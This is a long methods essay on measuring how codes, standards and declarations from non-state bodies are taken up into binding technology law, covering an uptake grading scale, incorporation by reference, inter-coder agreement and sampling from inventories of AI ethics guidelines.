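# Measuring how non-state soft law documents are taken up into binding technology regulation

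## Soft law, its non-state authors and how it reaches legislation

In 1996 the Canadian Standards Association, a private body that writes standards for electrical devices and business processes, adopted a voluntary code for handling personal information. Four years later Canada's Parliament put the code's ten principles into Schedule 1 of the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000). Section 5 requires organisations covered by the act to comply with the schedule's obligations. The association's *Draft Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information* has a sentence on consent that differs from the one now in force by two commas.

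The Canadian code was soft law, a loose name for written norms that have no legal force of their own, whereas the act is binding. Eliantonio, Korkea-aho and Mörth (2023), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Soft Law*, list guidelines, recommendations, codes of conduct, standards, policy guidance and technical notices among the forms of soft law, and concede that generations of researchers have failed to define it clearly. Much of the disagreement is about who can write it. Kovács-Tahy, in *Introducing the Roles of Soft Law*, quotes a definition that would exclude the Canadian code, because it limits soft law to what states agree among themselves to order their relations without enforceable obligations.

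*Learning from the Ethics of AI* (Rochel, 2022) codes 41 sets of AI ethics guidelines on three properties: whether the norm is binding, who issued it (states, international organisations, NGOs, companies, research institutions or a mixture), and what legally relevant effects it can have. It records authorship without taking a side in the dispute over whether non-state documents count as soft law. This approach is more useful for measurement because readers can apply their own definition of soft law to the same data.

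Non-state soft law is a written set of norms that has no legal force of its own and comes from a body other than a government or an organisation of governments. Binding law means the statutes, regulations and treaties that courts or regulators can enforce. Uptake occurs when a soft law document causes its name, ideas or wording to appear in binding law. Resemblance alone does not establish uptake, since a law and a declaration may both draw on an older text, or their drafters may have independently reached the same answer to the same problem.

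Uptake is also narrower than influence. Rochel identifies three ways a norm can matter to law without creating legal effects: as a stage on the way to a binding rule, as an aid to interpreting existing rules, and as a forum for debating future ones. A declaration that prompts ministers to discuss future rules but does not affect any legal text has the third kind of influence but no uptake.

### What each kind of author can offer

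A church offers moral authority. A legislator who follows its teaching on embryo research or care of the dying can appeal to a tradition that many voters share and that is older than the current dispute. But in a country of many faiths, a statute can hardly cite one church as its reason, so legislation will probably draw on a church's ideas more often than it names the church.

Professional societies bring expertise, and their members will have to work under the resulting law. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, on the ethics of medical research with human participants, is the best-known document of this kind. The legal scholar Jan Klabbers, in a chapter that Eliantonio and colleagues summarise, would replace the term "soft law" with "epistemic authority", because its influence comes from a claim to knowledge. Klabbers criticises soft law as government by an elite and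 blames it for populist backlash.

NGOs have less text to offer and rely more on public pressure, which can make inaction embarrassing. In the same handbook, René Urueña and Rafael Tamayo-Álvarez see civil society organisations less as promoters of finished norms than as groups that change what people think the law could do. If they are right, a good part of NGO influence leaves no wording to trace.

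Standards bodies offer drafters the most convenient material, which is ready-made text. It comes in numbered clauses, often already worded with "shall", and the affected industries have already argued over it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, describes a strong federal policy in favour of "voluntary consensus standards". These come from private or international organisations whose procedures provide openness, balance, due process, a right of appeal and decision by general agreement. A regulator who adopts one gets some of the legitimacy of a consultation along with the text.

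Companies know what is technically feasible and what it costs, and if a large company already follows a rule, legislators can see that it is workable. But a company that writes a code is writing rules for itself, so the code tends to need another backer before a legislator can use it. Many documents have mixed authorship, with firms, academics and campaigners all signing.

### The border with state texts

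Several documents that people often discuss as soft law count as state documents. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines came from an organisation of governments. The Belmont Report of 1979, which set out principles for research on human subjects in the United States, came from a commission that Congress created. The EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came from an expert group with a mandate from the European Commission. When legislation draws on such a text, governments are to some degree taking up their own work. The three are still useful as comparisons, because a difference in uptake between them and private documents would give some indication of how much state backing matters.

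Most doubtful cases can be settled by asking who controlled the wording and whether the text bound anyone before a legislature or regulator acted. The Canadian code is a mildly doubtful case because the heading of Schedule 1 calls it a "National Standard of Canada", a status conferred by the Standards Council of Canada, a federal body. That approval gave the code standing but bound no one, and a private committee had written the text, so it remains non-state soft law. The Catholic Church is doubtful for a different reason, which is that the Holy See signs treaties and exchanges ambassadors. Its statements of moral teaching belong with the private documents, unlike the treaties it signs.

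The EU's harmonised standards are a harder form of soft law. The European Commission asks one of three standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, to write technical rules in support of a piece of EU legislation. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard remains formally voluntary, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) that it has jurisdiction to interpret harmonised standards. EU Law Radar summarises the outcome by saying that the standard "forms part of EU law" when a national court sends the Court a question about it.

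Legislators sometimes reserve a place in law for a standard before it is written. A count of uptake should keep these standards separate, because their inclusion in law is weak evidence that private documents persuade legislators.

The arrangement is also changing. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems behind the proposal. According to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026), the regulation would let other standards organisations contribute and would clarify when "common specifications" can be used in place of a standard that is not ready. The Commission adopts common specifications itself, so greater use of them would shift authorship from private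 bodies to a public one. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pressed the Commission for more openness from the private organisations that write the AI standards.

### Statutes, regulations, treaties and recitals

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In the United States and Canada, a regulation is a rule that a minister or agency makes under a statute, and it usually holds the technical detail. In the EU, however, a regulation is legislation in its own right and applies directly in every member state, while a directive binds each state to a result and leaves it to write the national rules. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but in many countries it applies to a hospital or company only after the national legislature implements it.

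EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for what follows. The *Joint Practical Guide*, the EU institutions' drafting manual, says recitals must not contain "normative provisions or political exhortations" and must use non-mandatory language. The articles, which the guide calls the enacting terms, set out the duties.

In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor GmbH v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2005), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a preamble has "no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from a regulation's articles or reading them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. A German exporter had claimed a refund on cheese sent to Yugoslavia, and the customs office wanted the money back because the cheese was for processing. A recital in the preamble of the relevant regulation described refunds as calculated for cheese meant for direct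 consumption. The court held that the exporter could still keep the refund if the cheese fitted one of the product codes in the annex.

A private document that appears only in a recital has at most helped to explain the law, without adding a duty to it. The drafting guide puts consultations that the EU treaties do not require towards the end of the recitals, in a stock phrase saying that a named body "was consulted". That phrase proves only that somebody asked for the body's opinion, not that anyone followed it.

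### Five routes into law

The simplest way for soft law to reach legislation is for drafters to copy it. The Canadian statute names its source in a heading, but drafters can also copy sentences without credit, and translation can then make the copying harder to detect. The *Joint Practical Guide* instructs EU drafters to show translators which passages are based on existing wording, because translators may otherwise translate an unmarked quotation freely. Phrases from an English-language declaration might therefore be recognisable in the English version of a directive but not in the Finnish one.

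A law can also incorporate a document by reference, which means naming it without reproducing its text. *Incorporation by Reference* describes this as the typical way a US agency turns a private standard into a mandatory rule. In 2026, the *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains, held 20,071 records and 8,463 distinct standards, or between two and three records per standard on average. An archived description, *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database*, lists standards unique to government among the contents, so the total overstates non-state uptake by an unknown amount.

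A reference is static if it fixes one version of the document and dynamic if it follows later versions. ACUS explains that US federal agencies may use only static references. When the standards body publishes a new edition, the regulation still refers to the old one until the agency amends it, which can require a full round of public notice and comment. In the meantime, some agencies choose not to penalise firms that follow the newer edition. Anyone comparing a regulation with the standard it cites therefore has to find the right edition first.

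Naming a document does not make every sentence in it binding. ACUS advises agencies to specify which portions become mandatory. The Canadian act provides that "should" in Schedule 1 indicates a recommendation, not an obligation.

Model building codes are the standard example of private texts written to be adopted as law. ACUS cites *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), in which a US appeals court held that a private party could post local law that had incorporated such a code, because the law was in the public domain. The court distinguished such codes from documents that private groups write for other purposes. The same distinction matters when comparing adoption rates, because a building code that no town adopts has not served its purpose, while a medical declaration that no statute mentions may still govern how doctors behave.

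In the third route, binding law takes up a concept from a soft law document but not its wording. Kovács-Tahy traces the "polluter pays" principle from a 1972 OECD recommendation, through a 1975 recommendation of the European Communities, to Article 130r of the EC Treaty. The Court of Justice then applied it in a case about British farmers and nitrate pollution. The OECD is intergovernmental, so this is a comparison case, but the path would look the same for a private author. This route is the hardest to prove, because an idea may already be in wide use by the time it reaches a treaty, and a three-word phrase is weak evidence of its source.

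A legislator can also leave a private standard formally optional but tie payment or market access to compliance with it. The 1965 law that created Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, treated hospitals accredited by a private commission as meeting most of the conditions for payment. Harmonised standards work in a similar way for manufacturers who want to sell in the EU. A firm may prove compliance with the law by other means, but at its own expense and risk, so many firms have little practical choice but to follow the standards. Searching legislation only for duties would miss these provisions.

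Finally, a court can bring a private text into the law without any change to legislation. In *James Elliott*, Irish Asphalt had supplied stone aggregate to a building firm. Irish law required goods to be of "merchantable quality" and fit for their purpose. Those terms contain no technical limits, and the Irish High Court took the limits from the Irish version of a European standard, which the aggregate failed to meet. The Court of Justice left that use of the standard to national law. Uptake of this kind appears only in judgments, so a study that searches only legislation will miss it.

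### Policy diffusion and the state of the evidence

Political scientists study a related subject, policy diffusion, on which leading journals have published hundreds of articles over fifty years, according to *The Diffusion of Policy Diffusion Research in Political Science*. Under the usual definition, which *Transnational diffusion* takes from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, diffusion occurs when one country's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Gilardi (2016) treats diffusion as a process and distinguishes it from convergence, which is an outcome. Countries can end up with similar laws without having influenced one another.

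Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, name four widely accepted mechanisms by which policies spread, though they find the set patchy. A government learns when it adopts a policy that worked elsewhere. It competes when it changes a rule to attract or keep investment, and it emulates when it adopts a policy that respected peers have, whether or not the policy works. It is coerced when a lender or a stronger state leaves it little choice.

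Private authors appear in policy diffusion research, but mostly in minor roles. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007) describes a school of thought that traces policy norms to communities of experts and to international organisations. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) includes activists and business people among those who carry policy lessons between states. Diffusion scholars usually count government policies and explain them by other governments' policies, whereas uptake starts from a document that no government wrote.

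The two processes are easy to confuse. Suppose one country copies a private code into its statute and a second country copies that statute. The code's wording now appears in both laws, but the second legislature may never have read the code. Counting both laws as independent adoptions would double the code's apparent persuasiveness.

No single study follows non-state documents into law across bioethics, privacy and environmental law, so the evidence has to come from separate literatures. According to Eliantonio and colleagues, lawyers ask what courts and administrators do with soft law, social scientists ask how it shifts power between parliaments and private actors, and scholars of international relations ask whether it has any effect. Diffusion research offers statistical methods and long runs of adoption dates, mostly for government policies. Legal scholars know the private documents well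 but tend to study them one at a time, and they have much less to write about when a document never reached a statute.

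## Grading how far a law has taken up a document

The uptake grade scores, from 0 to 5, how much of a declaration reached a statute. A paragraph can explain this for a single declaration, but comparing forty requires a score. The grade is a working tool built for that comparison, not an established measure, and another researcher could reasonably draw the lines between grades elsewhere.

Coders grade each provision separately and give it the highest grade whose question they can answer yes. The law gets the same grade as its highest-graded provision.

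| Grade | What the law contains | Question for the coder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No trace | Do all the questions below get a no? |
| 1 | Mention in a recital or debate | Does the document's name appear in a recital, an official record of debate or an annex without legal force? |
| 2 | Borrowed concept | Does a binding provision use an idea that is distinctive of the document? |
| 3 | Copied or closely paraphrased text | Does at least one full clause match a clause of the document, with most of the content words in the same order? |
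| 4 | Duty to comply with the named document | Must somebody open the document to find out what the law requires? |
| 5 | Full text reproduced | Does the law print all of the document's norms and give them legal force? |

A grade describes only the legal text. A grade of 2 or 3 indicates only apparent uptake until someone has shown that the document caused the resemblance, because both texts may draw on the same older source.

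A law scores 1 rather than 0 if it names the document. A recital that refers only to recognised ethical standards stays at 0 unless the drafting record shows which standards the drafters had in mind. Grade 2 needs more judgement. "Transparency" appears in too many documents to count, but a rule that a committee independent of the researcher must approve each experiment is specific enough to trace. Grade 3 requires shared wording, excluding stock legal phrases such as "shall take appropriate measures". Text matching can identify candidates for grade 3, but a person should decide.

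A law does not get a 4 just for citing a document. An appeals court quoted by the Congressional Research Service said that some standards named in law "define one's legal obligations" while others "serve as mere references". Nevada's brain-death statute gets a 4 because it requires doctors to follow named medical guidelines, while a regulation that lists a standard as further reading gets a 1.

Some provisions give a document legal effect without quite creating a duty to follow it. The EU's harmonised standards and the old Medicare rule on accredited hospitals both reward compliance but allow another way to meet the legal requirements. Coders can grade these provisions as 4 and mark them "conditional", so that analysts can calculate results with and without them. The mark may also change over time. Korkea-aho's *EU Soft Law in Domestic Legal Systems* describes the EU's reference documents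 on the best available techniques for controlling industrial pollution, which were non-binding guides for the authorities that issue permits. In 2007 the European Commission proposed that no permit should allow emissions above the levels in these documents. This would in effect have made them binding, but the revision was still under way when Korkea-aho wrote. These are state documents, but a private one could become binding in the same way.

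The line between 4 and 5 is easier to draw, since it separates citing a document from copying its text into the law. The U.S. Senate's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026), a bill on copyright in standards, relies on the same distinction. A law that reproduces the whole text gets a 5. Canada's privacy act does this, and US drug regulations did while they included the text of the Declaration of Helsinki. A law that reproduces only a few clauses and doesn't require anyone to follow the rest gets a 3.

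The top step of the scale adds no legal force, because material that a US agency identifies but does not reprint still becomes binding law, as Bremer (2022) explains in a teaching guide for law faculty. A 3 is not necessarily weaker than a 4 either, since a sentence copied into a statute binds as firmly as a cited standard. The scale measures how much of the document is visibly present in the law, so legal strength needs separate entries.

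### What to record beside the grade

A law that copies one sentence about consent from a soft law document and applies it to every company in the country gets a 3, while a regulation that makes a handful of pipeline operators follow a 200-page standard gets a 4. Most people would say the copied document had the larger effect, but the grades don't show this. Five further entries supply most of the missing information.

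The record should show which version of a document the law cites. In April 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled in a dispute over ten standards from the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), a private body. The 2018 edition of a model building code had incorporated the standards, and Philadelphia, among other places, had adopted that code as law. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), ASTM had since updated nine of the ten, so a coder who compared Philadelphia's law with the current standards would be reading the wrong text for those nine. The record should also show that the standards entered the law indirectly, through the building code.

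To measure how much of a document a law has taken up, coders can count the document's numbered clauses and record how many the law makes binding. *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* (Bremer, 2013) says that agencies often adopt a standard only in part or with substantial changes. Optional passages need a separate count. The Third Circuit reasoned that even the non-mandatory portions of the ASTM standards "still have legal effect", because a reader may need them to understand the mandatory ones.

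Coders should mark each borrowed duty as weaker, equal or stronger than the original, because a law can copy a document's wording almost exactly and still weaken its duties. Suppose a code requires written consent and a statute copies the sentence but adds "where practicable". The wording is nearly identical, so the grade is still 3, though the duty is much weaker.

A 2005 EU directive on unfair commercial practices can hold traders to voluntary codes they have signed. It applies where the commitment is firm and verifiable, the trader advertises being bound by the code, and the breach is likely to sway an average consumer's decision. Korkea-aho says this makes the codes "virtually binding". But the directive doesn't name any codes, so grading by a search for names would give every code a 0. Each code should instead be graded as a conditional 4 that binds signatories only.

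The record needs a start date and, if the provision was later repealed, an end date. Otherwise a document that a regulator adopted and then dropped looks the same as one still in force.

### Static and dynamic references

Those who adopt a static reference can read the full text before it becomes law, but a dynamic reference allows a private committee to change the law later by revising its own document, without a vote in any legislature.

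American courts have long treated the adoption of another body's future rules as a problem of delegation, meaning the transfer of lawmaking power to others. In *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), which *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* (2013) quotes, California's Supreme Court accepted that a state may adopt another jurisdiction's existing rules by reference. Adopting its future rules, the court said, was "generally held to be an unconstitutional delegation of legislative power". Bremer thinks the risk is greater when the rules have a private author. She also objects on practical grounds that the public loses its chance to comment on each change and the agency stops judging whether the new edition still serves the public.

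The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) bans dynamic references by US federal agencies, limiting incorporation to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved. A neighbouring section, eCFR's *What is the proper language of incorporation?*, requires the rule to use the words "incorporated by reference", to give the title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, and to state that the publication is a requirement. The regulation therefore has to supply most of the evidence a coder needs for a grade of 4. States can set similar limits. For example, an Illinois rule headed *Incorporation by Reference* excludes later editions.

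Congress has been less careful about adopting private standards than it requires its agencies to be. The federal drug statute defines adulterated and misbranded drugs partly by standards in the United States Pharmacopeia, a compendium that a private organisation publishes. Violating the statute can be a crime. Stark (2018) argues that this arrangement is unconstitutional because Congress gave the organisation no "intelligible principle" to guide it. Its defenders cite precedent and practical necessity.

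The practical case for dynamic references is serious. Bremer cites the federal workplace safety agency's complaint that the standards in its rules quickly go out of date, and that employers then struggle to obtain the old editions. Some agencies cope by sending staff to the committees that write the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission does this with the North American Energy Standards Board, a private body that has revised its standards in response to the commission's orders. When the commission then incorporates a revised standard, it is partly taking up its own wishes, so a study of private influence should give such cases less weight.

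The two kinds of reference should also be counted differently. An agency that replaces the 2015 edition with the 2020 edition has decided twice that the document deserves to be law. A dynamic reference should count as one adoption, however many editions follow, because the legislature made only one decision.

### The dispute over access

Grade 4 provisions are common in the United States. According to the Pro Codes bill, more than 23,000 sections of federal regulations incorporate standards. Many of those standards are private property. Bremer reports that in 2010 ASTM earned about $35 million of its $54 million operating revenue from selling publications and only about $2 million from members' fees. ASTM's toy safety standard, which federal law makes mandatory, cost $71 in 2012.

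Courts have disagreed about whether a standard keeps its copyright once it is law. The court in *Veeck*, the case about model building codes, did not let copyright survive. The Congressional Research Service notes that two other appeals courts did, one for a guide to used-car values that state insurance rules cited and the other for the American Medical Association's billing codes. More recent courts have mostly avoided the question by asking whether free posting is "fair use", an exception to copyright. In a case that ended on appeal in 2023, a nonprofit won on that ground for 184 of 217 standards, including every one that a law had incorporated verbatim. The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling extended the reasoning to UpCodes, a for-profit company that had posted the ten ASTM standards. The ruling is preliminary, and the court said it lacked good evidence on how much the posting would hurt sales.

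The American National Standards Institute responded that copyright revenue pays for writing and maintaining standards (ANSI, 2026). Senators reintroduced the Pro Codes bill on 19 March 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026). The bill would preserve the copyright in a standard if the owner lets the public read it online for free. Pauley, testifying for the National Fire Protection Association, supported the bill as a fair balance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes it because it believes nobody should own the law, and says that the volunteers who draft standards don't need copyright as an incentive (EFF, 2026). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers also opposes the bill, but it told a House committee that the bill would force nonprofits to give their work away (ASME, 2026).

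The bill would not require owners to allow printing or downloading. A researcher could read each standard on a screen but might have no lawful copy to run through text-matching software, so grading the documents that reach law most often would remain slow manual work.

### Checking that two coders agree

Grades are unreliable if they depend on who assigned them. The usual check is to have two coders grade the same provisions independently. Suppose they agree on 40 of 50 provisions, or 80%. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If each coder gives a 0 to half the provisions, they will both give a 0 by chance a quarter of the time, and chance matches on the other five grades might bring the total chance agreement to 35%.

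Cohen's kappa removes the luck. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was available beyond chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 0.69

So the coders achieved about 69% of the possible agreement beyond chance. With only 50 provisions, the margin of error is wide, about 0.17 either way by a standard approximation, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.86.

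A kappa of 0.69 is high enough for broad comparisons. If half of the standards in a sample reached grade 4 and only a tenth of the church declarations did, coder error of this size would be unlikely to explain the gap. But this kappa is too low to rank individual laws one grade apart, because the coders disagreed on one provision in five.

Where the disputes fall also matters. If all ten were between a 2 and a 3, the two coders would still count the same number of laws at grade 4 or above. Plain kappa cannot show this, since it counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 0 against a 5. Weighted kappa suits an ordered scale better because it gives partial credit for near misses. The coders should then rewrite the rule that caused the disputes and test it on new provisions, because they will naturally agree on ones they have already discussed.

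### Degrees of similarity or a yes/no count

Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, argue for treating similarity between policies as a continuum, partly because earlier studies measured adoption in different ways. Berry and Berry counted a state as an adopter once it had a lottery, whatever the lottery's rules. Glick, studying the "right to die", counted court decisions that widened patients' rights together with decisions that restricted them. Mooney and Lee instead graded state abortion laws on a five-point scale of permissiveness. Linder and colleagues argue that scholars who count adoptions have always chosen a threshold of similarity, often without stating it. A yes/no count also discards information, since it does not distinguish a statute that took one clause from one that took forty.

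One argument for coding uptake as yes or no is that a company either has to follow a document or does not. Coders also agree more easily on binary codes, and some statistical methods depend on them. For example, estimating the hazard, the chance that a law takes up a document in a given year if none has done so before, requires an event with a date, which a sliding score does not provide. The steps of the uptake grade are also ordered but not equally spaced, so an average grade of 2.7 has no clear meaning.

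Recording grades first and choosing a threshold later lets researchers use either the grades or a yes/no count, whereas grades cannot be recovered from a yes/no count alone. A study of binding force might count everything at 4 or above, plus any 3 whose copied text imposes a duty. A study of ideas would count everything at 2 or above. Researchers should fix the threshold before they look at the results, because with five possible cut-offs there is a fair chance that one will appear to support whatever theory they are testing.

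## Choosing which documents to study

Legal scholars mostly write about soft law that reached a statute, so a study that takes its cases from their work will have many high uptake grades and no way to explain them. Choosing famous documents creates the same problem, since fame often follows from uptake. Few people would remember the Canadian Standards Association's privacy code, for example, if Parliament had not included it in a schedule to an act.

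A researcher who studies only the declarations that laws took up can't tell whether a feature common among them is linked to uptake. Suppose 100 declarations exist on some technology, and laws took up only the ten famous ones. Eight of those ten use precise wording, so the researcher might advise the next author to write precisely. But 72 of the 90 forgotten declarations are also precise. The rate is 80% in both groups, so precise wording is not associated with uptake in this example.

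| Wording | Taken up | Not taken up | Uptake rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 8 | 72 | 8 of 80, or 10% |
| Vague | 2 | 18 | 2 of 20, or 10% |

Precision made no difference. The famous ten were mostly precise because declarations in general were mostly precise.

The answer depends on how many of the forgotten declarations were precise. If only 45 were, 15% of precise documents and 4% of vague ones would have been taken up, and precision would appear to help. If 86 were, the rates would be 9% and 33%, and precision would appear to hurt. The ten famous documents are the same in all three cases, so studying them further can't show whether precision helps.

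### Building the list

To avoid studying only successful documents, a study can draw its cases from a sampling frame, a full list of documents that includes those never taken up into regulation. A good inclusion rule is one a coder could have applied on the day a document was published. "Codes on personal data that private bodies published between 1975 and 2015" meets this standard, but "influential privacy codes" does not, because a code's influence is only known later.

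In *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues started from 730 candidate documents. They dropped 53 that they could not access, 69 that were drafts or not in English, 98 that did not address AI ethics and 74 that prescribed nothing, which left 436. As a check, they blindly re-coded a tenth of the candidates and got a kappa of 0.71, about the same level of agreement as in the earlier invented example. Their selection rules suit a study of vocabulary better than a study of uptake, because they exclude technical standards, and regulators incorporate thousands of those.

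Each document should enter the frame on its publication date. If documents enter only when somebody endorses or catalogues them, the frame will omit those that nobody noticed. Publication dates can be hard to establish. The *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, compiled by the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, gives no year for the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed body. It dates a Canadian research council's statement to 2019, although the statement's title includes the year 2017.

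The follow-up period is how long a document has to be taken up before the researcher records a failure. Canada's privacy code took four years to become binding law, but the "polluter pays" principle took about fifteen to get from the OECD to the EC Treaty, so a five-year limit would wrongly count the principle as a failure. A 2010 declaration has also had far longer to reach a statute than a 2024 one, so a raw comparison favours whatever features were common in 2010. Researchers can correct for this by counting only uptake within, say, eight years of publication and excluding documents published more recently than that. They can also estimate the hazard, the rate of uptake among documents not yet taken up, which uses each document for as many years as it has been observed.

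A grade of 0 means only that a coder found nothing in the places searched. Coders should therefore search the same jurisdictions for every document of a given type. Otherwise they will tend to search more countries for a famous declaration than for an obscure one. International declarations also have more chances to be taken up than national codes, since any legislature in the world might use them, so coders should record how many legislatures each document was aimed at.

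Duplicate entries inflate the number of failures or successes, depending on which documents they repeat. AlgorithmWatch's inventory lists both the French government's Villani report and an Internet Society policy paper twice, under two names for the same author. When a document has been revised, Gornet and colleagues keep only the latest version, but a law can copy only an edition that existed when it was being drafted. It is safer to treat all editions as one entry that includes the date and text of each.

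### What the existing lists cover

The US Department of Health and Human Services publishes the most useful ready-made list in bioethics, the International Compilation of Human Research Standards. In April 2026 it listed over 1,000 laws, regulations and guidelines from 131 countries. It deliberately leaves out the ethics codes of medical and other professional bodies, so researchers cannot use it to select soft law documents, but they can use it to find laws that may have drawn on them.

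The *International Compilation of Human Research Standards* (2024), maintained by OHRP, an office of HHS, is incomplete even as a list of laws. It omits state and provincial rules, so it would exclude Nevada's brain-death statute even if that statute concerned research. It also mixes mandatory and voluntary texts without marking which are which. Its European volume includes both a 2001 EU directive on clinical trials and the 2014 regulation that repealed it, so coders have to check what is in force.

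For environmental law, the closest thing to a sampling frame is the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, an online database of attempts to put ecological principles, such as legal rights for rivers, into law. Its home page has given 599 initiatives in 56 countries, while Kauffman (2026), in *The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor*, gives over 550 in 44 countries, so anyone who quotes a total should cite its source. The database is especially useful because it records failures. Its *Initiative Index* includes, for example, a Green Party attempt to give animals legal capacity in Germany, which failed in 1990.

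Successes still seem to be over-represented. Climate Chance's *The multifaceted conflicts of civil action on climate feature both legal successes* (2024) cites Kauffman's earlier finding that authorities had adopted 70% of the initiatives and rejected only 16%. Campaigners rarely do that well with legislatures. The counting rules in Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Codebook* may partly explain this, because they merge repeated attempts at the same legal provision into one initiative. A group that loses three ballots and wins the fourth appears as one success and no failures. But "failed" also includes laws that passed and were later repealed, which a study of uptake should count as successes with an end date.

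The bigger problem is how the database selects private declarations. Under the codebook, one qualifies only if it has entered a formal process, or if it has documented support from several organisations or communities and has involved people beyond its authors. The stated reason for including such texts is "their demonstrated influence on normative development and formal legal change", which comes close to choosing documents by the outcome under study. The status "approved" also doesn't mean that a law took up the text. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor gives that status to a scientific society's 2018 declaration on Lake Ohrid, which had only been signed. Researchers can use the database to compare well-supported declarations, but not to work out what share of all NGO declarations reach law.

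AI has far more lists of documents. An early review by Jobin and colleagues, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found 84 sets of principles or guidelines. Gutierrez and Marchant led a much larger search at Arizona State University, which found 634 "soft law programs", a category that includes standards, certification schemes and voluntary bans. *Soft law 2.0*, an account of the same project, counts 158 sets of principles among them. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 guidelines.

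| List | Size | Date | Main drawback for studying uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 2019 | Small |
| Gutierrez and Marchant | 634 | Programs from 2001 to 2019 | Many government programs |
| AlgorithmWatch | 167 | Last updated April 2020 | Duplicates and undated entries |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Published 2023 | Less than half the size of the 2024 list |
| Gornet and colleagues | 436 | Published 2024 | No standards, and only documents that earlier studies cited |

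Even the sizes of the inventories are uncertain. AlgorithmWatch reports 167 guidelines on its inventory's main page but 173 on the page describing the project. It stopped accepting submissions in April 2024 for lack of money, so documents from the past two years will need a new search.

A study of non-state documents can use only part of these lists. According to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, the public sector created 36% of the Arizona State programs, and alliances that included governments created another 21%. That leaves at most about 270 of the 634 programs created without a government. AlgorithmWatch classes only one entry in its inventory as the work of a religious institution, the Rome Call for AI Ethics from the Pontifical Academy for Life. One document is too few to show how often church documents are taken up into binding regulation.

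The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many documents both miss. Gornet and colleagues counted 159 documents in AlgorithmWatch's inventory and 595 in a list from the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation. The two lists shared 122 documents, so the Council's list contained 77% of AlgorithmWatch's. If it also contained 77% of the documents AlgorithmWatch missed, the total would be about 775, with some 140 on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because compilers borrow from one another and tend to miss the same obscure documents.

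Where no list of documents exists, researchers can start with the organizations that issue them. They might take every national medical association, or every trade body in the data-processing industry, and collect all the codes and statements each one issued between two dates. This is slow, but an association's archive also holds the statements that nobody quoted, so the sample includes failures as well as successes.

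### When uptake is rare

Most documents in a large sampling frame will never have been taken up into binding regulation, and coding all of these in detail would waste effort. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) addresses the same problem using data on pairs of countries, in which only 1,042 of 303,814 observations were of countries at war with each other. It recommends collecting every event and a random sample of non-events, usually no more than two to five for each event, because additional non-events soon add little information. A researcher can begin with equal numbers of each and add non-events until the margins of error are small enough.

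Suppose a sampling frame has 1,000 documents, 20 of which were taken up into law. The researcher codes all 20 and a random 80 of the other 980. Uptake in this sample is 20%, ten times the true rate of 2%. To correct for this, the researcher gives each sampled document that was not taken up a weight of 980 ÷ 80 = 12.25, and each document that was taken up a weight of 1.

| Wording | Successes | Sampled failures | Failures after weighting | Uptake before weighting | Uptake after weighting |
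|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 14 | 32 | 392 | 30% | 3.4% |
| Vague | 6 | 48 | 588 | 11% | 1.0% |

Weighting corrects both the success rates and the comparison between precise documents and others. Precise documents appear 2.7 times as likely to succeed in the raw sample, but the true ratio is 3.4. Weighting requires knowing how many documents are in the sampling frame, which is another reason to build the frame before looking for successes.

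King and Zeng warn against selecting cases where an event occurred and cases where it did not in different ways. In their example, a study compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of the population. The patients differ from the sample in having sought medical care as well as in having cancer. A study of uptake would have the same flaw if it took its successes from citations in statutes and its failures from an inventory of AI principles. The successes would be mostly technical standards and the failures mostly manifestos, whatever the real causes of uptake.

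To include every success, the researcher also has to identify successes across the whole frame. Searching legislation for each document's title is quick enough to do for 1,000 documents, but it misses copying without credit. The random sample of apparent failures provides a check. If the researcher read those 80 carefully and found three that laws had copied without credit, the frame would probably contain about 37 hidden successes, nearly twice as many as the title search found. The researcher would then need a better search method before estimating anything.

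### Languages and lost documents

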